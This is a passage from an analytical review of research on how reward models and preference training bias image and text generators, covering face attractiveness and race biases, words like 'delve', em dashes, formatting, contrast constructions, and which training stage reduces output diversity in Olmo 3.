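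D2-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.343, improved on the starting model in all four dimensions, and won a comparison judged by humans. But it differs from the other methods in more than the correction, so the table alone does not show that correcting the reward preserved the variety. Removing the correction from D2-Align worsened its results on every measure the researchers compared, and adding the learned vector to other methods reduced their collapse. These more direct tests make a good case that the reward's own bias caused much of the narrowing.

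All of these losses are relative to FLUX.1 Dev, which is not a base model. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) say in *Position*, a paper on the aesthetics of image generators, that the model's developer had probably already tuned it to produce attractive images. If so, part of the narrowing may have happened before the experiment started.

### Faces

Colour and gloss are easy to see, but the same reward models also score some depictions of people higher than others, a pattern that would be hard to notice in any one picture.

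In October 2026, Mannering and colleagues reported a study in which 47 people ranked sets of four faces and then rated how attractive they found each face. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. The main analysis looked only at the two real photographs in each set, so the quality of the generator could not affect the result. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when asked to rank by aesthetic preference and when asked to rank by "image fidelity/quality", though the effect was smaller with the second instruction. Because the ratings came after the rankings, having ranked a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

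The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these choices. Attractive generated faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive real ones on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The researchers chose this pairing to make the effect visible, so the result shows a weakness of such leaderboards but not how distorted existing ones are.

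To test the reward models, the team used an editing model to change 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "young" and "pointy nose", in 100 photographs. It changed one attribute at a time, at four strengths, producing 16,000 pictures. The team calculated how closely each reward model's scores followed the strength of each edit.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
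|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP (control) | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

The first five models learned from human comparisons and the two controls did not. CLIP is the more useful control because several of the other models started as copies of it. If CLIP's scores do not particularly favour attractiveness and the scores of those models do, the preference data are the likely source. LAION-Aesthetics is a less clean control because it also learned from human judgements of how pictures look, though not from comparisons of this kind. The low figure for ImageReward is consistent with the user study, since ImageReward's raters had instructions about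 fidelity and matching the prompt but none about personal taste. However, this is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than its raters' instructions.

Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit that makes a face more attractive may also change the lighting or remove blemishes in the picture. They therefore also tested HPSv3 on two collections of real, unedited photographs, and found a correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and score in both. For four of the reward models, the correlations on pictures from five generators ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The bias is thus much weaker in ordinary use than the edited pictures suggest, and attractiveness explains at most about an eighth of the variation in scores there. A simple adjustment of each score for the predicted attractiveness of the face reduced these correlations to 0.11 or less.

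Even a weak bias can matter once a generator optimizes for it. After the team trained one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on PickScore, both generators' faces had higher predicted attractiveness and were noticeably younger and more often female. The team also used ReNO, a method that raises the reward by adjusting the starting noise and leaves the generator unchanged. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α at first produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimization against HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. The optimization moved the images away from the prompt, although the HPSv2.1 score is supposed to reflect, in part, how well an image fits its prompt.

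Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same method to study race and gender. For a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they searched for starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman. Then they optimized the noise for a reward model and checked who was in the resulting picture. With HPS, a classifier labelled the person White in 89.2% of the pictures that had started with a non-White person. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that started with a White person nearly always still showed one after optimization. When the researchers minimized the reward instead, non-White people mostly kept their appearance.

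In a second experiment they scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". Matching stereotypes to prompts would not produce that pattern, so it looks more like a general advantage for White faces. Some pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so the sets are not perfect counterfactuals.

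CLIP is not a clean control here, because it moved more than a third of the non-White pictures towards White without having seen any preference data, and it tended to rank Black people last. HPS is derived from CLIP and may have inherited part of this bias and strengthened it. The researchers also used CLIP in the classifier that labels who looks White, so an error in CLIP could affect both the optimization and the measurement. The reward model's bias on attractiveness thus seems to come mostly from the preference comparisons, and its bias on race partly from pretraining.

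The findings on gender appear to conflict, but the studies used different prompts. In a ReNO test with HPSv2.1 and prompts about faces, Mannering and colleagues saw 61 faces change from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named occupations, and found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of pictures of women into pictures of men. For these prompts, the reward models' scores followed American employment statistics, with higher scores for men in jobs that mostly men do. A reward model may well score women higher for "a face" and men higher for "a doctor", so it is risky to describe such a bias as a preference for one group without naming the prompt.

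Optimizing for PickScore made pictures dim and muted. It also raised the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual, by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men.

### Requested ugliness and average taste

Guo and colleagues asked what happens when a user wants something unattractive. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to call for features that raters usually mark down, such as blur, gloom or a chaotic composition. A generator then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. Given the rewritten caption, a reward model should score the second picture higher if that picture fits the caption better. A language model judged whether it did, and its judgements agreed well with those of human checkers.

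HPSv3 picked the right picture 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 managed 56.5%, ImageReward 76.2% and PickScore 85.1%. CLIP and BLIP, which have had no preference training, reached 91.3% and 96.5%, so models of this type can handle the captions. One caption described a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus and a mood of loneliness. HPSv3 scored the picture that matched it at 11.89 and a conventional one at 14.56.

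Generators trained on such rewards had the same problem. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP, failed to get any closer to the unusual request in about 64% of cases. Flux Krea did best in the FLUX family, although it also had preference training. Its developers started from a less processed version of the model and trained it towards their own taste, partly to avoid "the AI feel". Either the starting model or the taste it was trained towards could explain why it did better.

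Real art also scored poorly. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically get 10 to 15. Some reward models scored a set of about 10,000 artworks lower on average than images from early generators such as DALL-E mini. HPSv3 was trained on photographs and AI pictures, so paintings fall outside its training data, and Munch's low score could reflect that as much as any bias against distress or distortion. The test with rewritten captions is more convincing because it uses the kind of picture these models normally score.

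One could reply that the reward models are working as intended, since they are built to predict which picture most people will choose, and most people may well choose a pleasant street over a bleak one. Guo and colleagues accept this, writing that the behaviour "should not be interpreted as a technical failure". They criticise the goal of serving an average person who does not exist.

The reply is reasonable for a plain request, since a user who asks only for a street has given the generator little to go on except common taste. It is less convincing when the user has asked for gloom, because HPSv2's raters had instructions to consider the match with the prompt. It is unknown whether those raters would have chosen the gloomy picture. Guo's checkers judged which picture fitted the caption better, and people can still prefer the one that fits less well.

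The reply is correct for attractive faces, since people do choose them and the reward models predict this. But people chose them even when asked about image quality, so a developer who uses the score to measure quality is also measuring attractiveness. For race, there is no evidence either way, because Abdel Magid and colleagues did not ask people to rank the same pictures.

The reply is weakest on gloss. For a prompt about minimalism, Chen and colleagues show an oily, over-rendered picture that HPSv2.1 scored high and a human rater scored low. Shen and colleagues found that as they gave the HPSv2-trained generators more data, scores from several public reward models kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human viewers, but if its ratings match theirs, those reward models had stopped predicting average taste and were rewarding an exaggerated version of it.

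## Stock words, dashes and formatting in text

Researchers have swapped reward models in image generators and compared the resulting pictures. Nobody seems to have done the same for "delve", the em dash or "it's not X, it's Y", which are among the best-known features of chatbot writing. The evidence on these comes mostly from counts before and after training, and from choices that people or reward models make between texts with and without the feature. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because a rise during training could come from SFT, and a preference among raters matters only if training passes it on.

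### Stock words

In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, the word "delves" went from 0.21 uses per million words of abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found 21 words with a similar unexplained rise that ChatGPT also overused. When GPT-3.5 rewrote about 10,000 abstracts from 2020, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. The rate in Wikipedia, news text and older scientific abstracts was at most about 3 per million, so simple imitation of such text is an unlikely cause. The overused words also differ between models. Given the same task, GPT-4o mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words, but it used "underscores" 1,049 times, up from 60.

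Juzek and Ward tested whether raters like these words by asking 201 people in India to choose between two GPT-3.5 abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. Across all 607 ratings, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the stock words, but the difference could easily be chance. In the half of the pairs where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people chose the version without stock words about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they very slightly preferred the version with stock words, which could also be chance.

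By 2024 many people had learned to associate "delve" with chatbots, but the raters who shaped GPT-3.5 had not, so the result doesn't show that raters never liked the word. The design also put the stock words at a disadvantage, because an abstract that has to include "surpasses" will read badly if the paper makes no such comparison.

Juzek and Ward (2025) improved on this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* by taking the words from a model's output. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue each first half. The Base version had only been pretrained, while the Instruct version had also gone through SFT, preference training with DPO, and safety training. Each produced more than two million words. The adjective "nuanced" increased the most proportionally, from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct.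 "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

A rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the Base sample, so the exact size of these increases is unreliable. "Radar" is also high on the list, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject. The overall pattern is more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list also includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of chatbots.

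The second half of the study was a rating experiment. Instruct wrote 500 short abstracts from keywords for each of 50 papers. Juzek and Ward discarded any that contained one of the 21 notorious words, so that "delve" could not skew the results again. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up its words' percentage increases in frequency from Base to Instruct. Then they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts for each paper and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The two versions averaged 105 and 104 words.

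The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and about 90% were from Africa. Because many failed the attention checks, hurried or gave up early, 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings remained. Participants chose the version with more stock words in 52.4% of those ratings.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The main test gives a probability below 1% that chance would produce such a result, but it treats the ratings as independent, even though a little over 200 people judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report its estimate of the preference, 0.524, as overwhelmingly significant, but they compare it with zero instead of 0.5, which would be an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only one and a half standard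 errors above 0.5, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eight.

Participants chose the high-scoring version in only 46.6% of ratings when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and in 54.5% when it did not. Readers may have become as suspicious of "nuanced" as of "delve", but Juzek and Ward noticed the difference only after the fact and ask for more data.

The exclusions may have hidden part of the effect. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried, badly paid raters use certain words as a quick sign of quality. If so, excluding participants who hurried would remove some of those who behaved most like real raters.

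Comparing Base with Instruct also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two versions differ in other ways. Juzek and Ward consider SFT an unlikely source because nobody has shown that it adds stock words. But SFT on other chatbots' answers could also pass on stock words such as "underscore". Even if the preference for stock words is real, it is very small compared with an eightyfold increase in "nuanced", and whether it explains that increase depends on how strongly training amplifies a preference.

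#### The dialect hypothesis

A popular explanation for "delve" is that the raters came from countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is supposedly more common. Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially frequent. The check could have missed a real difference because most of the samples have only about a million words. "Delve" occurs about twice per million words in news text, so if people in one country used it twice as often, that country's sample would contain perhaps four uses.

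The 2025 experiment had no comparison group from Europe or North America, so it can't settle the matter. Dialect may also be the wrong thing to look for, because raters choose between texts they didn't write and might be impressed by words they rarely use themselves. Age is another possible explanation, since raters tend to be young and nearly all of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

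### Em dashes

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted the em dashes in essays by twelve models from five companies. Most of the models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, and then ten more with an instruction to write plain prose without headings, lists or bold type. The table shows some of the results.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With formatting forbidden |
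|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 (range 0.33 to 17.12) | |

GPT-4.1 used about three times as many dashes as the human average, but fewer than the most dash-filled human essay. Four of the twelve models were below the human average. Whether a model overuses the dash therefore depends on the model and on the kind of prose it is compared with. In a second run, GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 em dashes per thousand words when explicitly told not to use them.

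Freeburg compared the base and tuned versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 0.49 dashes per thousand words, a very rough figure based on only four dashes in 8,186 words. The tuned model used none, a more reliable result because two tuned Llama models produced no dashes in about 40,000 words of the main test. Tuning seems to have removed dashes from Llama's writing, so Llama is a poor model for studying why other models use so many. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for GPT-4.1 or Claude, because their base models are not public.

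Freeburg's own explanation is that the em dashes come from markdown, a notation for web text that uses symbols such as asterisks and hyphens to mark headings, lists and bold type. Models see a great deal of markdown in pretraining and, in this account, learn to use dashes to mark a text's structure. When told to write plain prose, they drop the headings and lists but keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Preference training strengthens or weakens the tendency.

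Almost any theory would predict that dashes survive an instruction that doesn't mention them, which weakens the argument. Freeburg also points out that the em dash isn't part of markdown's syntax. Across models, formatting and dash use aren't strongly correlated. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct used twice as much formatting as Claude Opus 4.6 but no dashes. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because a high dash rate can be explained as amplification by later training and a low rate as suppression.

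In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, the blogger Goedecke favors old books in the training data as the explanation. GPT-3.5 hardly used the dash, and GPT-4o used it about ten times as much. Between the two models, AI companies began scanning printed books for training data, and Goedecke suspects that many of them dated from the decades around 1900. Dash use in English peaked around 1860, at about 0.35% of the word count.

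That peak is 3.5 dashes per thousand words, so even a model that used dashes as often as the average book of 1860 would use only a third as many as GPT-4.1. Old books might explain GPT-4o's rate, but something else would have to explain the rest. The Llama base model also fits the theory badly, because its rate is far below that of present-day essays, although Meta may have used different books. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation and wonders why models would copy the period's punctuation but none of its style.

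The dialect hypothesis fits the evidence worst. Goedecke found that em dashes made up 0.022% of the words in a collection of Nigerian English, against 0.25% to 0.275% in English generally. If raters had favoured the punctuation of their own dialect, ChatGPT would use fewer dashes than most people. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different collections and may have been counted differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in the wrong direction.

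That leaves the possibility that raters like dashes, perhaps because they make prose sound conversational or educated. Goedecke mentions an interview clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company added more em dashes because people liked them. If that is accurate, the dashes were at least partly a product decision, as the Midjourney look may have been. But neither Freeburg nor Goedecke tested the preference. This would be easy to test by giving people the same passages with dashes or with commas and asking which they prefer.

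### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is much easier to study, because a program can remove bold type or a list from an answer without changing the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) begins with about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of the winning answers and 4.5% of the losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%, respectively. The winning answers were also longer, so length or better content may explain some of these differences.

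When GPT-4 judged a different set of comparisons, the gap for bold type was far wider, with bold in 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing ones. Zhang and colleagues also say that GPT-4 favors emojis and people do not. The human votes are less clear, since emojis appeared in 0.73% of winning answers and 0.62% of losing ones, so any human preference for emojis is slight.

To isolate the effect of each feature, Zhang and colleagues made 200 counterfactual pairs per feature by removing that feature from answers. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, the one with a list in about 76% and the one with emojis in about 87%. Reward models agreed on bold type but not on emojis. One, FsfairX, chose bold type in 95.5% of pairs and emojis in only 15%. No people judged these pairs, but in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people who judged counterfactual pairs for lists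 mostly chose the version with a list.

Zhang and colleagues next traced the bias to the data by training reward models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers. They first removed every comparison that contained the feature, then added a small number in which the formatted answer always won. The table shows how often each reward model then preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer. An unbiased reward model would score 50%.

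| Training data | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Comparisons with the feature removed | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| The same, plus 0.14% planted pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| The same, plus 0.35% planted pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus 0.70% planted pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |

For lists, a planted share of 0.14%, or about 100 pairs at most, was enough to produce most of the effect. Planted pairs are unusually effective because the two answers differ only in formatting and the formatted one always wins. In real data, bold answers sometimes lose, and they differ in many ways from the answers they are paired with. But the first two rows, which involve no planted pairs, show that GPT-4's ordinary choices were enough to create a strong bias.

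The bias also carried over to models trained with these reward models. Zhang and colleagues used several of them to train a Llama model with DPO, and every resulting model used more bold type and more lists than before. Bold type increased more when the reward model's data contained extra bold pairs. Even the reward model that had seen no formatted comparisons produced some increase, so removing those comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem. It also meant deleting 57% of the data.

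Researchers have traced a formatting bias from the preference comparisons through the reward model to the answers. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the second and third premises. It is less certain that the bias is an error, at least for lists, since people seem to like them too.

### "Not X but Y"

People often complain about sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey", but the pattern has many variants and is useful for correcting a mistake. How much chatbots use it compared with people depends on the genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compared three Claude models with human writers and found that in speeches the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal questions and answers, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the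 number of genres tested. Boggia attributes the habit mainly to preference training and to advertising copy in the pretraining data, but says the link to preference training is inferred from Juzek and Ward's work on words.

In a larger study, *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in 5,285 answers by five commercial models. It appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as in a collection of human texts, though these ratios are approximate because the human texts answered different prompts and contained only 38 examples. A language model then sorted 307 of the models' uses, and people checked its work. Only four were wrong in some way, but 52.8% were unnecessary, typically because nobody had suggested X or the answer had already ruled it out. Among 33 human uses, a third were unnecessary.

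In English, the strongest growth may be in a related but plainer phrase, "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared language-technology papers from 2019 and 2026. The rate of "rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per thousand words, while "instead of" became less common. In papers that GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, wrote from real titles and abstracts, the rate was about 2 per thousand. GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase no more than the 2019 papers did, so the habit is recent, at least in OpenAI's models.

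Zamaraeva and colleagues then looked for a preference for the construction in four public datasets of comparisons. The figures below are odds ratios, adjusted for length. A ratio of 1.37 means that an answer with the construction beats an equally long answer without it about 58% of the time, if their chances would otherwise be even.

| Dataset | Judge | rather than | not only X but Y | X, not Y | not X but Y |
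|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the AI judges did, while the opposite was true of bold type. But careful, well-informed answers may contain more contrasts, in which case raters would be rewarding the care and not the phrase itself.

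To test the effect of the phrase separately from the quality of the answer, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave four reward models 424 sentences from real papers, with and without the "rather than" clause. All four scored the sentence higher with the clause. Much of the gain came from added length, since a different clause of the same length produced more than half of it. The original clause still scored higher than the substitute in about 70% of cases. The four models belong to one family, and because each sentence had only one substitute, the content of the clause could still explain part of the difference.

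Peng and colleagues found a similar preference in Mandarin. Three of five reward models usually chose "not X, but Y" over "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, preferred the construction equally whether or not the context called for it. It described one such sentence as "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it for reading smoothly and passionately.

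The evidence from training is much less clear. Both studies examined the open Tülu 3 models, whose preference data are public. In the English papers, "rather than" was no more common after preference training than after SFT, although the preference data slightly favoured it. In Mandarin, "not X, but Y" did become more common after preference training, but the data did not clearly favour it. Preferred answers contained it 14.7% more often than rejected ones, and the gap disappeared once Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and for the share of Chinese characters. Both results rest on few examples, but taken at face value, they mean that how much the preference data favoured a construction did not predict whether training would make it more common.

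Peng and colleagues also found that nearly all of the open models they tested used the construction less than people do. The models that use it heavily are commercial, and their preference data are secret.

The third premise requires that the reward favoured the construction itself, but a reward for sounding honest or careful could also spread such constructions without favouring them directly. The UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from models that received randomly chosen instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the odds of "not X but Y" were 1.34 times as high with an instruction to be honest as with one to be helpful, and the odds of "rather than" were 1.15 times as high. This is only a hint, because the models date from 2023 and an instruction is not the same as training.

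Comparisons of single answers may also miss what annoys people about the habit, because a rater who sees one short answer has little chance to notice that many others use the same contrast. Two of the study's authors read 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing where each came from. They found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but seldom agreed on which. They estimated that about half of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader.

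### Which habits have evidence of a preference

The evidence that preference training encourages particular formatting is strongest for lists. People chose responses with lists in controlled comparisons, and a reward model trained on such preferences made a language model produce more of them. The controlled comparisons for bold type used only GPT-4 and reward models as judges. These favored bold type, and people's votes suggest that people do too. GPT-4 also favored emojis, but there is little sign that people do.

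Human raters' choices are modestly associated with contrasts such as "rather than", and reward models score these contrasts higher in controlled tests, but nobody has run a controlled test of them with people. A controlled test of stock words with people found a preference so slight that it may not exist. No experiment on preferences supports any of the explanations for the em dash. "Delve" and the em dash, the two most notorious signs of AI writing, are therefore among the habits with the least evidence that raters wanted them. The evidence is better for OpenAI's goblins, because the company could inspect the reward itself.

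## Which stage of training narrows a model's output

The second premise is that preference training caused the convergence. Many people assume this, and in one well-known case they were wrong about how the model had been trained. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher known as Janus, described odd habits in text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model. Asked "are bugs real?", it repeatedly said, in almost the same words, that there was no one answer. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci, an older base model, spread its choices fairly evenly. When Janus changed some words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, it often reached nearly the same ending. The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF.

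Janus then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. By then Janus had been discussing the behaviour as an effect of RLHF for months with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. The explanation was easy to believe because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding high-scoring answers rather than for matching the variety of human text.

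In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had done the work, repeated some of the tests with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and it did not settle on 97. They also compared it with text-davinci-002 and the base model behind both on a few other requests for random numbers, and no model consistently gave the narrowest range of answers. They saw no sign that RLHF narrows a model's output more than other fine-tuning does.

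That small test measured only how evenly each model spread its probability over the next number. A model can be narrow in ways that such a test misses. Janus's post relays an anecdote about an OpenAI model that ended all its stories with a wedding party after training too long on a reward for positive sentiment. Such a model could still vary its word choices quite freely within each story.

The correction rules out RLHF as the cause, but people's preferences may still have been responsible. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers, and said that its training used the same human feedback data as the RLHF version of InstructGPT. Raters' preferences therefore influenced which answers the model learned to imitate, even though its own answers were not scored by a reward model.

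### Early comparisons between stages

Researchers can better identify which stage narrows a model's output when they have checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues measured variety among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts, which roughly correspond to repetition and default features. According to the literature review in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), RLHF reduced both kinds of variety in summaries, on several measures of wording and meaning, but made no meaningful difference when the task was to follow instructions.

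Karouzos and colleagues list three studies that point to other stages. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) traced the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step, a study of storytelling found the steepest drop at DPO, and a study of reasoning found it at SFT. The reasoning study measured variety by how much it helped in solving problems. After SFT, a model's first attempt at a problem was more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right fell.

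These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But none of them varied the training data separately from the training method. If SFT narrows one model's output and DPO narrows another's, the cause might be the examples used in each stage rather than the method.

### Three lineages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues looked into this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the rest belong to three lineages:

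- Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning from two models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and had a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning. These came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
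- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions. The main measure was the mean embedding distance between the answers, with any written reasoning removed. It averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The table shows the change at the first two stages, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

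| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | −38 | −23 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

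Reinforcement learning then changed the averages only slightly, raising Think's by 4 points and lowering Instruct's by 5. Think ended with 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct with 34%.

Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at SFT, which fits every task, and Instruct as collapsing at DPO, which fits summaries and some of the reasoning tasks. But even in Instruct, SFT removed more variety than DPO on average, and far more on stories, contested questions and users' requests, which are closest to the writing people complain about. On this evidence, preference training was not the main cause of narrowing in either lineage's open-ended writing.

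These figures do not rule out DPO as a cause of narrowing, partly because Instruct's SFT figure is a net result. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and this second round of SFT restored some of it. DPO then removed part of what remained, including some of the variety just restored. The two lineages are therefore not independent tests of two datasets.

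The other reason is that the stages come in a fixed order. If either SFT or DPO alone would cut a model's variety to 40% of its starting level, and neither could push it much lower, then whichever came first would appear to cause nearly all of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues give much the same explanation for Think's small DPO effect, which is that SFT had left DPO little to remove. If they are right, we can infer very little from the −4 about what DPO would do to a model that was still varied.

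RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model's output. But its rewards were not based on people's preferences, so this result does not test RLHF. Most of the RL-Zero models also improved much less than the others. On GSM8K, these models' first answers were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have kept their variety largely because they changed so little.

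The table mostly shows a loss of variety in meaning rather than wording. On stories, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while a corrected version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the stories became more alike in content even as their wording became more varied. The study is therefore good evidence about repeated content but weak evidence about mannerisms, which embeddings barely register. Both kinds of measure may miss some repetition. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that story openings and emotional arcs became less varied even in models whose training was supposed to preserve diversity.

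#### Answering without written reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format could make the answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each answer with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to reply at once. The embedding distances with and without reasoning were 0.051 and 0.052 on GSM8K, and 0.091 and 0.102 on contested questions. Since removing the reasoning did not restore the variety, they conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

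They also write that variety did not recover on any task, but their detailed results include exceptions. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news summaries, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. These summaries were also much worse. A language model judge preferred 98% of Think's news summaries to the reference versions, but only 50% when Think wrote them without the reasoning. Part of the recovered variety probably comes from summaries that are bad in different ways. The conclusion looks sound for most of the other tasks.

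#### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, which is not a harmful side effect. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety on tasks with checkable answers both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, about half of the base model's answers were correct. The mean distance was 0.172 among all its answers and 0.135 among the correct ones. Think got about 15 of 16 right, and its corresponding distances were 0.051 and 0.050. The mean distance therefore fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones. By this subtraction, about 70% of the overall drop came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the remaining 0.036, about 30%, came from the removal of incorrect ones.

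The study itself reports 57% to 64% for its mathematics tasks, apparently from a different calculation, so the exact shares are uncertain. The differences between tasks are too large for this uncertainty to explain. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions about format.

Stories have no correct answers, so this method doesn't work for them. A judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, which suggests that some of the lost variety was poor writing. How much is unknown, and it matters for any claim that training worsened a model's prose by making it more uniform.

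### A second lineage, and models without RLHF

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instead tested whether a model can choose between options with stated probabilities. They told it to choose, for example, A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked it 200 times. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares, so a model that always chose A would have an error of (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

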